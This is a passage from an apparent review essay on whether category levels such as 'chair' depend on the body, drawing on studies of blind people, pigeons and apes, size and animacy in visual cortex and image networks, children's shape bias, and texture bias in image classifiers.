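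The simplest step would be to repeat Rosch's feature-listing task with blind and sighted people. Mamus and colleagues already have lists from both groups for words like "dog", and could collect more for "animal" and "collie". If both groups list more features for "dog" than for "animal", but few more for "collie", then blind people would have the same basic level as sighted people. Researchers could also calculate category utility separately from each group's lists and check whether it is highest at the same level.

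Naming and recognition are harder to test fairly, because the way researchers present a thing can favour one level. A recorded bark identifies a dog but rarely a collie, so it would make "dog" look basic for everyone. Chairs, tools and fruit are more suitable because people can explore them by touch. Blind people and blindfolded sighted people would first name each object freely, then confirm or reject a spoken name at each of the three levels. The researchers would need to compare results across levels within each group, because blind people may well be faster overall at recognising things by touch.

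Birds would be especially useful to test because Rosch's students interacted with them almost entirely by looking at them, which a blind person cannot do. If people born blind still prefer "bird" to "animal" and to "robin", neither watching birds nor handling them is likely to be the reason. If blind people who know birds well by their songs prefer "robin", like Tanaka and Taylor's birdwatchers, expertise can make the basic level more specific even without sight.

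An experiment with people born without hands could use pictures, but familiar names would still make it hard to separate the effect of the body from that of language. Invented tools with nonsense names at three levels, like those in Murphy's experiments, would avoid this problem. Each middle-level category would need its own grip when people used their hands, but a foot could hold all the tools in a top-level category in the same way. The tools' visible features would be spread evenly over the three levels. After practising with the tools, people would name them and confirm names as quickly as they could.

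| Account | Level hand users should prefer | Level foot users should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Body account | middle | top |
| World-structure account, counting only the tools' own features | the same as foot users | the same as hand users |
| Communication account | whichever level the task makes useful | whichever level the task makes useful |

A world-structure account that includes grips as features would predict the same result as the body account, so the experiment could not distinguish them. It would still show whether a change of limb can shift the preferred level, which is the most disputed fact.

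Researchers could also test people who start to use a prosthesis as adults, both before and after the change. Their language and upbringing would stay the same while their way of gripping changed, as with the ski glove in Casasanto's research on left and right. They would need plenty of practice before the second test. *Artificial limb representation in amputees* notes that people guide a prosthesis largely by sight, since it gives them little sense of touch.

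Few people are born without hands, and the studies tested between one and seven of them. Such small samples seriously limit what the studies can show about recognition times, where the expected differences are about a tenth of a second or less. Sample size matters less for naming, because people usually prefer the basic-level name so strongly that even one foot user who regularly wrote "tool" under a picture of a hammer would stand out.

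## Animals with other bodies

Pigeons have no hands, do not sit in chairs as people do and never learn the word "chair". If they can still treat chairs as one kind of thing, a learner can acquire the category without human movements or human names. Pigeons cannot name what they see, so psychologists have to find another response to use in place of a name.

### Sorting without words

In 1964, Herrnstein and Loveland used food rewards to train pigeons to peck at slides that showed a person and to ignore slides that did not. A bird could succeed by memorising the slides, so new slides are needed to test whether it has learned the category. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) trained pigeons to pick out trees, bodies of water or one particular person, and the birds did almost as well with new pictures as with familiar ones.

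The psychologist Edward Wasserman and his colleagues at the University of Iowa developed a version closer to naming. A photograph appears in the centre of a screen, and the bird gets food if it pecks the correct one of the four keys around the photograph. In *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence*, Urcuioli compares this to the "name game" that parents play to teach young children what things are called.

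The method can also compare levels by giving cars and chairs separate keys in one task and a shared key in another. If the basic level is easier for the bird, the bird should learn the task with separate keys sooner and do better on it with new photographs. Guessing gives 25% correct with four keys but 50% with two, so researchers convert both scores to a common scale, on which 78% with four keys is equivalent to 89% with two.

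### Cats, flowers, cars and chairs

Bhatt, Wasserman and colleagues (1988), in *Conceptual Behavior in Pigeons*, trained 16 pigeons with ten slides from each of four categories. In one such experiment the categories were cats, flowers, cars and chairs, and the objects varied in size, colour, position and background. The pigeons scored 81% on the old slides and 64% on new ones. Another experiment replaced cats with people and used 2,000 slides, each shown only once, so remembering individual slides could not help the pigeons. Over 50 days, four pigeons went from guessing to 70% correct.

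Pigeons needed to see several examples of a category to recognize new ones well. *Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008) describes a later study in which pigeons trained on one example of each category scored 27% on new pictures, barely above chance. Those trained on four examples scored 45%, and those trained on 12 scored 62%.

The pigeons were no slower or less accurate with cars and chairs than with cats and flowers. If the body account holds that people recognise chairs through sitting, this result is a problem for it, because pigeons should then find chairs harder than flowers.

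Pigeons learned the usual categories better than arbitrary groups, even though the experimenters rewarded both. Wasserman's team gave some birds the usual categories and others groups that each mixed cats, flowers, cars and chairs. After about 40 days, the birds with the usual categories scored 79% and the others 44%. When half the cats required one key and half another, the birds tended to confuse the two sets of cats. Across all the categories split this way, 56% of errors stayed within a category, compared with 33% expected by chance.

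So chairs look somewhat alike to pigeons. But any group with some visual similarity among its members should be easier to learn than a random mixture, so the comparison does not show that "chair" suits a pigeon better than a category like "chair or flower".

### One photograph, two levels

Lazareva and her colleagues came close to testing this. In 2004 they trained four pigeons to sort the same 32 photographs of cars, chairs, flowers and people in two ways. Sometimes there were four keys, one for each category, and sometimes there were two, one for cars and chairs and the other for flowers and people. Overall, the birds learned the four basic categories sooner than the two broader ones. On new photographs they scored 68% with four keys and 71% with two. Relative to chance, they did better at the basic level, because guessing would give 25% with four keys and 50% with two.

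However, the advantage in learning came only from the cars and chairs. The birds took about equally long to learn the two levels for flowers and people. They often confused flowers with people, which suggested that similar categories are hard to separate but easy to combine.

Lazareva, Soto and Wasserman (2010), in *Effect of between-category similarity on basic level superiority in pigeons*, tested this explanation. They first measured similarity in eight other pigeons, without teaching them to sort anything into four groups. Each bird got food for pecking at photographs from one category, and its mistaken pecks at unrewarded photographs showed which other categories it saw as similar. The researchers used these mistakes to draw a map that placed similar categories close together. They then trained four new birds with different pairs, combining cars with people and chairs with flowers.

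| Categories sharing a key | Distance on the pigeons' map | Level learned sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and chairs (2004) | 0.81 | basic |
| Flowers and people (2004) | 0.65 | no reliable difference |
| Cars and people (2010) | 0.58 | broader |
| Chairs and flowers (2010) | 0.44 | broader |

The new birds learned both broader categories before the basic ones. They still confused flowers with people, although the two no longer shared a key, so the shared key had not caused the confusion. The map does not fit these results perfectly. Cars and people were not significantly closer on it than flowers and people, yet the birds learned that pair in a clearly different order. With four birds in each experiment, such details are uncertain.

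Pigeons therefore have no fixed tendency to start at the human basic level. The order depends on how similar the categories look, much as people's preferred level in Hoffmann's experiment depended on how the drawings resembled one another. This supports the world-structure account, but similarity depends on the observer. When chairs were the rewarded category, 35% of the pigeons' mistaken pecks went to other chairs, 30% to flowers and only 14% to cars. Few people would find a flower almost as similar to a chair as another chair is. Category utility could easily favour a different level if it were calculated from pigeons' features instead of students'.

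The photographs may have exaggerated this difference. Lazareva and colleagues put every object on a plain grey background, balanced the colours and made all the objects cover about the same area. These controls prevented the birds from relying on accidental cues, but they also hid how much bigger a car is than a flower. The birds also didn't have to sort narrower kinds, such as office chairs and dining chairs, so neither experiment could show whether a middle level has an advantage over the levels above and below it.

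### Kingfishers, birds and animals

Roberts and Mazmanian (1988) tested pigeons, squirrel monkeys and people at three category levels. *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla* (Vonk, 2013) describes their experiment. The narrowest task was to tell kingfishers from other birds, the middle one to tell birds from other animals, and the broadest to tell animals from non-animals. People found all three easy. The pigeons and monkeys eventually learned to pick out animals, but failed with birds even after extra training, although "bird" was the basic level for Rosch's students.

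The subjects may have failed with birds because of the pictures they had to tell apart. Kingfishers look much alike, and most animals look quite unlike a landscape or a tool. Birds vary a good deal, and many share eyes, legs and colouring with the animals that the subjects had to reject. Other researchers later found that pigeons could learn to separate birds from mammals if they trained on enough examples (about 35). The pictures and the training therefore seem to explain the failure at least as much as any difficulty with the middle level does.

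Studies of apes give no consistent order of difficulty either. In earlier work by Vonk and Suzanne MacDonald, orangutans and a gorilla learned to pick out their own species, then primates, then animals in general. The orangutans found primates the easiest category, and the gorilla found them the hardest. Some orangutans learned to choose primates in only three sessions of ten trials, but Vonk acknowledges that they may simply have liked those pictures. In a later study, chimpanzees had the most difficulty with the broadest category. In *Concept formation in American black bear*, Vonk, Jett and Mosteller (2012) report that at least one of the three bears they tested could sort new pictures at every level.

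The apes differed among themselves, while pigeons and squirrel monkeys had the same difficulty. This is evidence against the body account, because if a humanlike body led to a humanlike order of levels, apes should resemble people more than pigeons do. The evidence is weak, since the studies used few animals and different pictures. Their "intermediate" categories, such as primates, are also often broader than the ones people prefer, such as "monkey" for a macaque.

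Vonk's 2013 study used a task that depends less on learning one rewarded category. Four orangutans and the gorilla saw a photograph and then chose which of two others matched it. In the first experiment, the correct choice showed an animal of the same species or family, such as another gibbon if the first photograph showed a gibbon. In the second, it showed a different species from the same class, such as a blenny for a stingray, both of which are fish. The orangutans matched at both levels from the start, while the gorilla improved with practice at the broader level. Correct matches still earned a reward, but the orangutans' early success suggests that they already saw some likeness among fish or among insects.

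### What a pigeon sees in a picture

All these experiments used photographs, which people design for human eyes. Weisman and Spetch (2010) point out in *Determining When Birds Perceive Correspondence Between Pictures and Objects* that humans have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, whereas birds have at least four and can see ultraviolet light. A photograph that looks lifelike to a person may have the wrong colours for a pigeon. A bird close enough to peck a screen may also see the picture out of focus.

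Differences in vision can change which categories an observer finds. Biologists had classified most songbird species as having males and females that look alike. In 2005, Eaton examined 139 of these species using plumage measurements and a model of bird vision, and concluded that the sexes look different to birds in over 90% of them.

Pigeons may not recognise a photograph as a picture of an object. In a 1994 study by Ryan and Lea, only one of six pigeons learned to tell two other pigeons apart from photographs, although pigeons readily distinguished live birds. In another study, pigeons sorted pictures of male and female human faces by surface texture rather than shape. Lazareva's team wrote that they did not assume their birds recognised the photographs as real objects.

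A pigeon that pecks the "chair" key may be responding to thin, dark uprights on a grey background. If so, the experiments are weak evidence of how pigeons perceive actual chairs. They still show that photographs of chairs look alike enough for an animal that does not sit in chairs to learn the category, which supports the world-structure account.

### Learning a category and preferring it

Pigeons can learn many categories that they are unlikely to form on their own. According to *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, they have learned to tell cubist from impressionist paintings, and benign from malignant breast tissue. Success at such a task shows that a bird can detect a difference that people chose to reward, but not that it would divide things up that way without the reward.

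The basic level is the level people prefer to use when they name things. Rosch's students knew the words "furniture" and "kitchen chair" but still wrote "chair". In the training studies, researchers chose the categories and took or selected the photographs, and a pigeon got no food if it grouped chairs with flowers when the task required it to separate them. Speed of learning is closer to a preference than success is, because it shows which division is easier for the bird, but the bird can only learn the divisions it is offered.

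Training can also create the category it is meant to reveal. Urcuioli explains that pigeons come to treat unlike things as equivalent when they learn to respond to them in the same way. In a 1992 experiment, Wasserman and two colleagues trained pigeons to peck one key for people and flowers and another for cars and chairs. The birds then learned a new key for flowers and another for cars, without seeing people or chairs. When people and chairs reappeared, the pigeons mostly pecked the new flower key for people and the new car key for chairs. Sharing a key had linked the members of each pair, much as sharing a name might for a child. Pigeon experiments can therefore support the communication account too, although people chose the keys that served as "names".

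Some experiments avoid this problem by looking at mistakes or at spontaneous interest. In 1982, Sands and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to report whether two pictures were identical. Zentall and colleagues report that the monkeys confused fruits with other fruits, monkey faces with human faces, and trees with flowers, although nobody had rewarded them for grouping these things. Pigeons rewarded for pecking at one set of photographs made 43% of their mistaken pecks at other members of the same category, compared with 25% expected by chance. *Mechanisms of object recognition* adds that this tendency was strong early in the experiment and slowly faded as the birds gained experience, which is consistent with the birds having had it before the experiment began.

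Murai and colleagues let infant monkeys, chimpanzees and humans get used to things from one category, then checked whether something from another category interested them more. According to Vonk, the results suggest that all three may spontaneously form superordinate categories, such as mammals, furniture and vehicles. The results do not show that the infants preferred these categories to narrower ones.

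A fair test could extend this method to real objects and several levels. For example, after an animal had lost interest in a series of kitchen chairs, researchers could show it another kitchen chair, an armchair, a table and a bush. The largest rise in interest would mark the division that mattered most to the animal. It would need to be free to smell the objects, see them in daylight and climb or land on them. Researchers could then list the features the animal can detect, including its own movements, and check whether category utility is highest at the same level.

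Objects that look alike but call for different actions would help to separate the body account from a world-structure account based on appearance. To a chicken, a worm looks rather like a small snake, but the chicken eats the worm and avoids the snake. It also pecks at sunflower seeds, which look nothing like worms. If an untrained chicken grouped the worm with the seed, that would support the body account, while grouping the worm with the snake would support the world-structure account. A pigeon could be tested similarly, by seeing whether it groups the back of a chair with the rest of the chair or with railings and branches, where it can also perch.

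## Size and animacy in the visual brain and in artificial networks

When people look at pictures in a brain scanner, without any training, their visual system's responses show two broad divisions, one between animals and lifeless objects and one between things that are large and small in real life. The division by size could come from the body, since people pick up small objects but sit on large ones or walk around them. Artificial networks trained on images have no body, so researchers can use them to test whether a learner needs one to arrive at this division.

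### Three zones

Konkle and Oliva (2012), in *A Real-World Size Organization of Object Responses in Occipitotemporal Cortex*, showed 12 people pictures of 200 large objects, such as cars and pianos, and 200 small ones, such as strawberries and safety pins. All the pictures were the same size on the screen, and none showed animals, faces or typical tools. The visual areas that respond to objects lie along the underside and outer side of the brain, towards the back. On the underside, areas near the midline responded more to large objects, and areas further out responded more to small ones. The outer side had a mirror image of this layout. Nearly all of this cortex responded to both kinds of object, but where the difference was clearest, one kind produced a response 1.5 to 1.7 times as strong as the other.

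These areas do not seem to respond to size itself. Their preferences stayed the same when the researchers enlarged or shrank the pictures. In another experiment, eight people closed their eyes and imagined objects at their normal size or at the wrong one, such as a peach as big as a car or a piano as small as a matchbox. The small-object areas in the left hemisphere still responded more to small objects imagined as giant than to large objects imagined as tiny, so they must respond to something else about small objects, such as shape or category. The large-object areas showed only a weak trend of this kind.

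Konkle and Caramazza (2013), in *Tripartite Organization of the Ventral Stream by Animacy and Object Size*, added animals. They showed 15 people 60 pictures each of large animals, small animals, large objects and small objects. They found three kinds of area, which responded most to large objects, to small objects, or to animals of any size. Two independent dimensions could have produced four. Across the cortex, the areas ran in the order large objects, animals, small objects, animals, large objects. Activity patterns for large and small animals correlated at 0.98, and those for large and small objects at 0.89.

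This layout is less clear when people view everyday photographs. Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, analysed brain scans of three people who each saw 8,640 photographs of 720 kinds of thing. They again found the division between animals and objects, and a stronger response to large objects in scene areas. However, face and body areas responded more to large animals than to small ones, and the supposed small-object zone responded most to small animals. These differences remained when the researchers kept only the kinds of animal and object used in the earlier studies, and they could not find the cause. Three people is a small sample, even with so many pictures each, but the three-zone layout now looks much less certain than the division by animacy.

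### Hands, landmarks and shapes

Konkle and Caramazza offered two explanations for the three zones. According to the first, an object's size determines whether a person uses a hand or the whole body to deal with it, whereas an animal's size matters less than what the animal intends to do. The brain might therefore process small objects in a zone that connects easily to areas for reaching, large objects in one that connects to areas for navigation, and animals in one that connects to areas for understanding others.

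The other explanation is that large and small objects look different. Large objects may tend to be boxy and small ones rounded, while animals have similar arrangements of parts whatever their size. Konkle and Oliva added that large objects usually fill more of a person's view. A car seen from 30 feet spans about 30 degrees, while a raisin at arm's length spans about one. The two explanations are compatible, since an object's form is usually related to its function.

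The experiment with animals could not separate the two explanations. Its small things were small enough to hold in one or two hands, and its large things were big enough to support a person. The researchers had in effect defined size by the human body, so a difference between small and large things would fit both explanations.

Stoinski and colleagues compared animacy and size with 13 other properties, using ratings from thousands of people. Ratings of whether a thing can move explained more of the activity in face and body areas than animacy did. In scene areas, ratings of whether a thing can be moved explained slightly more than size did. Being movable is close to an affordance, so a defender of the body account might cite this result, but the margin was small and no property did best in every area.

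Appearance seems to explain only part of the brain's response to animals. In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) chose animals that varied independently in how easily they could be recognised as animals by their visual features and in how far people saw them as agents with thoughts and aims. Each property explained a separate part of the brain's response.

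### Pictures that nobody can recognise

If the layout depended on knowing what a thing is for, it should disappear when people cannot tell what they are looking at. Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, tested this with "texforms". These are images that an algorithm generates from a picture, keeping some of its texture and rough form but not its clear outlines. A texform of a chair looks like a smudged patch of shapes.

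Responses to texforms were still broadly arranged by size and animacy along the whole visual pathway for objects. Measures of curvature and the middle layers of an image-recognition network both predicted the activity patterns well. Evidently, these areas can respond differently to a hammer and a sofa before the brain recognises either object.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the layout comes from people recalling how to use each object when they see it. It is weaker evidence about how the layout arose. If rounded things are usually easy to grasp, areas connected to hand control could have become sensitive to rounded shapes, either during a person's life or through evolution. These areas would then also respond to a rounded smudge.

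Coarse features don't explain everything, either. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* describes recordings from monkeys' brains. A program trained on the responses to ordinary pictures could tell large from small, or animals from objects, from the responses to texforms, but less accurately. *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* used pairs of images made of exactly the same pixels. People processed them differently depending on whether they saw something animate, so animacy can affect perception even when coarse features are the same.

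Texforms keep both shape and texture. Huang, Song and Liu (2022), in *Real-world size of objects serves as an axis of object space*, separated the two by scanning people while they looked at silhouettes or patches of texture. Only the silhouettes produced the usual layout by size. The researchers could use activity in the size-sensitive area to tell large objects from small ones 80% of the time with silhouettes, but not reliably with textures.

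### Networks without hands

Huang and colleagues also looked for the real size of objects in AlexNet, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They treated the network's list of numbers for each picture as a point in a space with many dimensions, found the 50 directions along which 50,000 pictures varied most, and removed these directions one at a time. The match between the network's responses and the objects' real sizes weakened significantly only when they removed the second direction.

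An untrained copy of AlexNet had no such direction, so the network had learned it from pictures. The direction also appeared in a copy trained on single objects without backgrounds, so learning it did not require seeing objects together, such as people next to cars. AlexNet could place objects by size from their silhouettes alone or their textures alone. It could have learned shapes and textures that tend to go with size, much as the brain areas seem to do with peaches, without representing how big a piano is.

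A map like the one in the brain requires more than a direction in a space of numbers. Doshi and Konkle (2023) made one with an older technique, the self-organising map, in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*. They started with a grid of 20 by 20 units, each tuned to some combination of AlexNet's features. For each picture, the algorithm finds the unit that fits best and adjusts it and its neighbours on the grid to fit a little better. After many pictures, nearby units respond to similar things.

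The finished grid had broad areas for animals and objects, and for large and small things, while grids built from raw pixels or an untrained network did not. The grid also responded to texforms much as it did to the original pictures, with correlations of 0.93 for the animacy map and 0.85 for the size map.

The model also differed from the brain in having a distinct area for cars but none for bodies. Size and animacy varied in perpendicular directions across the model, which gave four zones instead of the brain's three. Doshi and Konkle counted this as a mismatch, but it may be smaller than they thought, because studies using everyday photographs have since found clearer differences between large and small animals in the brain.

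AlexNet learned from labels that people had given to the pictures, which might have passed on human divisions. Self-supervised networks are therefore a better test. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, compared eight of them with the brains of 32 people, using 40 kinds of image. In each network, they found the units that responded most to faces and those that responded most to scenes, just as researchers find the corresponding areas in a brain. They then correlated the average responses to the 40 kinds of image:

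| Comparison | All images | Without the favoured category |
|---|---|---|
| Face units and the brain's face area | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Scene units and the brain's scene area | 0.93 | 0.83 |

As in the brain, the scene units responded more to large objects than to small ones, and the face units responded more to animals than to objects. Both results also held for texforms. People's brains responded more to cartoon faces and eyes than to objects, but the networks did not do so consistently. The networks had no hands, labels or tasks that involved handling anything, so a learner can acquire these divisions without acting.

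### What action could still explain

The networks learned from photographs of many objects that people made to fit their hands, such as mugs, so the human body could still have influenced how the networks divided objects by size. This matters less for the division between animals and objects.

Action could also explain why the brain processes these categories in separate places. Janini and Cichy distinguish between how visual features arise and what the brain uses them for. An area could learn the shapes of small objects from sight alone and still pass that information to areas that guide the hand. Visual experience cannot be the only influence on the layout, because people born blind also have areas that respond differently to animals and places. Connections to the rest of the brain, perhaps partly inherited, might explain this.

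Infants provide a test closer to the human case than networks do, because at two months they have hands but can do very little with them. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* reports how strongly brain activity correlated with each division, after controlling for four simpler visual features:

| Age | Animals and objects | Large and small objects |
|---|---|---|
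| 2 months | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 9 months | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Adults | 0.66 | 0.26 |

Both divisions were already present at two months, before infants could have learned them by handling things. The division by size was weak at first and more than tripled in strength by nine months. Infants learn to grasp during those months, but they also see much more, so the increase doesn't show that grasping mattered.

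### A space of mugs

The laboratory that studied body size and affordances has argued that action shapes how people see objects. In *Object Space is Embodied* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2024), people saw three mugs at a time and chose the one least like the other two. Other participants described how they would handle each mug, including which fingers would press on it and which way the palm would face. These descriptions explained 57% of the variation in how similar people found the mugs, while visual features taken from AlexNet explained 17%. Adding the descriptions to the visual features explained a further 49%. The researchers replicated the finding with unfamiliar objects.

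These figures probably exaggerate the role of action. People tended to group mugs with the handle on the right, and to separate top views from side views. Turning a mug changes how a person would reach for it, but it also changes how the picture looks. AlexNet had learned to recognise objects whichever way they faced, so its features may understate a difference that people notice immediately. A better test would compare pairs of mugs that look equally different, where some pairs need the same grip and others need different grips.

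Even if Xu and colleagues are right, their first experiment concerns differences within a single basic category, so it cannot show whether grip separates mugs from glasses or whether people would prefer "mug" to "crockery".

### From broad dimensions to "chair"

Size and animacy are too broad to identify a basic level. Chairs, beds, pianos and cars are all large and inanimate, as are kitchen chairs and armchairs. Size and animacy don't match superordinate categories either, since furniture includes small lamps as well as large beds.

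The texforms show most clearly that the broad layout does not depend on the details that let a person see that something is a chair. People could not recognise the texforms at the basic level, but the layout still appeared.

The size direction in AlexNet also did not depend on how broad the training categories were. Huang and colleagues trained one copy of the network only to distinguish living things from man-made ones and another to sort pictures into 19 superordinate categories. Both learned the same direction as the original, which was trained on much narrower categories such as "cab". Removing that direction from the original reduced its accuracy at naming pictures from 52.6% to 48.5%, so nearly all the information it used to distinguish categories was in other directions.

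The infant scans showed that the visual cortex already distinguished basic-level categories at two months, long before the infants could name a chair or sit on one unaided. That is hard to explain if each person's categories come from handling things or from the words they hear. But the cortex distinguished animals from objects about as strongly at that age, so the scans provide no evidence that the basic level comes first.

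## Shape and texture in children's word learning and in image classifiers

People can usually tell a chair from a bed by its outline, but not by its size or animacy. To measure how much members of a category look alike, Rosch and colleagues collected at least 100 pictures of each of 16 basic-level objects, four each from clothing, vehicles, animals and furniture. They discarded unusable pictures, such as those taken from odd angles, and picked four of each object at random from the rest. They traced the outlines, scaled them to the same size and laid one over another, then divided the shared area by the area covered by only one outline. If two shirt outlines share 60 square centimetres and another 20 are covered by only one of them, the score is 3.

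For 15 of the 16 objects, outlines overlapped more within the basic category than within the superordinate one. A shirt's outline, for example, overlapped more with those of other shirts than with those of trousers, a shoe and a sock. The exception had the smallest difference of the 16.

The researchers also made average outlines by drawing a line midway between two originals. Students who saw the average of two objects from one basic category named it correctly 78% of the time. Other students saw averages of two objects from different basic categories, such as a chair and a bed, and chose a superordinate category from a list of eight. They were right about a third of the time, but only because one of the two objects sometimes remained recognisable. When neither did, they did no better than chance, which suggests that a category like furniture has no average shape. Categories narrower than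 the basic level did not help, since an average of two sports cars was no easier to name than an average of a sports car and a sedan.

A listener who hears a basic name can therefore expect a particular shape. In another experiment, students saw a partly hidden picture for a fifth of a second and said whether it was on the left or the right. They were correct 81% of the time with no hint, 90% after hearing the basic name and 88% after hearing the subordinate name. Hearing the superordinate name did not help.

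Two details of the outline experiment limit what it proves. Rosch and colleagues compared each animal with one member of each of the other three kinds and averaged the results, so a dog's score combined its comparisons with a cat, a fish and a butterfly. That average cannot show that outlines separate dogs from cats. The pictures also showed things from the angles people find natural, such as chairs from the front and cars from the side. A bird that mostly saw chairs from above would compare different outlines.

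### Is this a dax?

When children learn a name, they tend to extend it to things of the same shape rather than the same colour, size or texture. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones demonstrated this shape bias in 1988 with an invented toy, the "dax". According to Scientific American, a researcher then brought out seven other toys and asked of each, "is this a dax?" Some had the shape of the dax but were larger or smaller, or were made of cloth or sponge instead of wood. Others matched its size and texture but not its shape. Young children mostly went by shape.

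The bias depends on what the child sees and hears. Smith, Jones and Landau report that children attend to shape systematically when they interpret a new word, but not when they judge how similar things are without hearing a new word. They also attend to texture or colour if the object has eyes or is not rigid, or if the new word sounds like an adjective or the name of a substance.

Smith and her colleagues think children learn the shape bias from names. A child who hears "cup", "ball" and "chair" finds that things with the same name usually have the same shape, and starts to pay attention to shape whenever someone names a solid object. *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002) tested this. For nine weeks, 17-month-olds repeatedly played with unfamiliar objects and heard their names. Objects with the same name always had similar shapes. The children came to expect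 that things sharing a new name would also have similar shapes, and they began to learn other object names much faster.

Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith (2004) later followed eight children who at first used fewer than 25 nouns (summarised in Nursery World's *shape and the first hundred nouns*). The children's attention to shape grew along with their vocabulary. That result alone could not show which caused which, so the training study is better evidence of causation.

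Other psychologists, including Paul Bloom, give names a smaller role. They think children already understand that objects come in kinds, and use shape because it is the best visible clue to an object's kind. Something shaped like a chair is probably for sitting on. If this view is right, children should be willing to ignore shape when they know what an object is for. Several early experiments found that they weren't willing to, but later ones found that young children, like adults, do name artefacts by function, as three-year-olds did with the "puk".

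Most of the other findings fit both views. A child who understood kinds might well use shape to answer "Is this a dax?" but not "which of these are alike?", because only the first question is about what kind of thing a toy is. A child who thinks a thing with eyes is an animal has a reason to examine its skin. The training study supports the learning view, because it changed the children's attention by changing what they heard. But the children also handled the objects, and an early grasp of kinds may have let them learn so quickly.

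If the bias comes from names, it supports the communication account of how each child arrives at "chair". But it doesn't explain why adults' names follow shape in the first place. The overlap between outlines is a better explanation for that.

### Moving the wug

The meaning of "the same shape" is not obvious. Smith (2005), in *Action Alters Shape Categories*, pointed out that rocking chairs, desk chairs and stuffed armchairs differ in their curves, angles and number of parts. They share a shape only when described very simply, as a horizontal surface to sit on and a vertical one to support the back. Children may have to learn to see things this way. In an earlier experiment, Smith showed two-year-olds models of common objects built from three or four simple blocks. Children who knew many object names recognised the models as easily as detailed toys, while those who knew few did not recognise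 them at all.

Smith thought handling objects might teach children which aspects of shape matter. In the 2005 experiments, children aged about two and a half were given a "wug", a lump of white foam as wide as it was tall. Some moved it up and down along a painted tree, and others moved it from side to side along painted grass. The experimenter then put the wug away and showed them two new objects, one taller than the original and one wider, and asked which was also a wug.

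Children who had moved the wug up and down tended to choose the tall object, and those who had moved it sideways tended to choose the wide one. Children who had only watched the experimenter move it showed no such pattern. In a second experiment, the object had two unequal bumps. Children who had held both ends and rotated it accepted more symmetrical objects as members of its category, while children who had held one end and pushed it back and forth accepted more lopsided ones.

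This is the most direct evidence so far that movement can change which objects a person groups together, because all the children saw the same object and heard the same name. Each condition had only 12 children, but the effect appeared in both experiments and with two ways of asking the question. Smith suggested that the children might have learned that people usually move long things lengthwise, or that the feeling of a long movement might itself suggest a long shape. Smith also suggested that they might have paid more attention to an object in their own hands.

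Smith concluded that if people used chairs to tame lions instead of sitting on them, they would represent the shapes of chairs differently. That conclusion goes well beyond what a test given minutes after a child moved a piece of foam can show. The effect also requires much less than a human body, since anything that can push an object along a line could in principle learn from doing so. The experiments changed which shapes the children included in one category, not whether they preferred broad or narrow categories.

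### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Many researchers once assumed that artificial networks also recognised objects by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures in which shape and texture disagreed. An algorithm combined the form of one object with the surface of another, to make a cat with elephant skin, for example. People and four networks then chose from 16 categories, including cat, elephant and chair. The networks had all learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

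| Viewer | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Texture is often enough to classify an ordinary photograph. A network that could only use patches of nine by nine pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues made texture useless as a clue by repainting every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, and the patch network's score fell to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same design trained on the original photographs.

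Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found less artificial ways to get a similar effect. Programmers often train networks on random crops of photographs, some as small as 8% of the picture, and a small crop of a dog may contain fur but no outline. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from about 20% to 28%. Combining larger crops, longer training and random changes to colour, blur and noise raised it to 62%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 77% to 71%.

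Hermann and colleagues also considered whether ImageNet's labels cause networks to rely on texture. ImageNet has many breeds of dog with similar shapes, so a network may have to use the texture of their coats to tell them apart. If this were the main cause, self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, should rely on texture much less. Some relied on it less and others more, but the differences were small, and all of them still relied on texture most of the time.

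### Fragments and whole shapes

More recent research has questioned whether the old networks preferred texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, pointed out that the mixed pictures had texture covering the background as well as the object, which gave texture an unfair advantage. People had answered by clicking icons that showed objects' outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

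Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, or smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture. The table shows how much of their original accuracy 20 people and three networks kept. CLIP is a vision-language model.

| Viewer | Shuffled, 9 pieces | Shuffled, 36 pieces | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
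| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Shuffling the pieces of an image preserves textures such as fur and metal, so a network that relied on texture should have coped well. The basic ResNet-50 instead lost most of its accuracy when the pieces were small. Burgert and colleagues concluded that it had relied on local shape, such as the curve of an ear. People see differently, but more because they use the shape of whole objects than because the network favoured texture. Networks trained on aerial photographs relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

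Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often could not tell what the textures in the mixed pictures were supposed to be. Their agreement about textures was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shape bias is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. With clearer pictures and separate scores for shape and texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no preference, while several large models, including the self-supervised DINOv2, preferred shape.

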